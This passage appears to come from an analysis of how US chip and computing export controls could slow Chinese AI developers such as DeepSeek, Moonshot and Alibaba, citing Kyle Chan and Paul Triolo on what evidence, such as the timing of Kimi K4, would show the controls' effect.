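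In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested using the quality of Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips as a test. DeepSeek and Zhipu have been working with Huawei on such systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the same article, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether these systems can handle long training runs reliably. A competitive model from one of them would be strong evidence that the controls had sped up an independent industry, particularly if its chips also contained Chinese-made processors and memory. Huawei's unit sales cannot show this, since the company could reach the same numbers with slower chips or old stock.

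Comparing companies after the February deadline could show how much the loss of American chips matters. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than developers that train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If rented chips are essential, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind those developers. But American companies have also become better at blocking distillation, which has already slowed Moonshot and Z.AI. Developers use other models' answers in post-training, so Chan expects blocked distillation to delay mainly the smaller updates between major models. Chan expects the loss of rented chips to delay the large pre-training runs. The timing of Kimi K4 will therefore be better evidence of the chip controls' effect than the timing of any update to K3.
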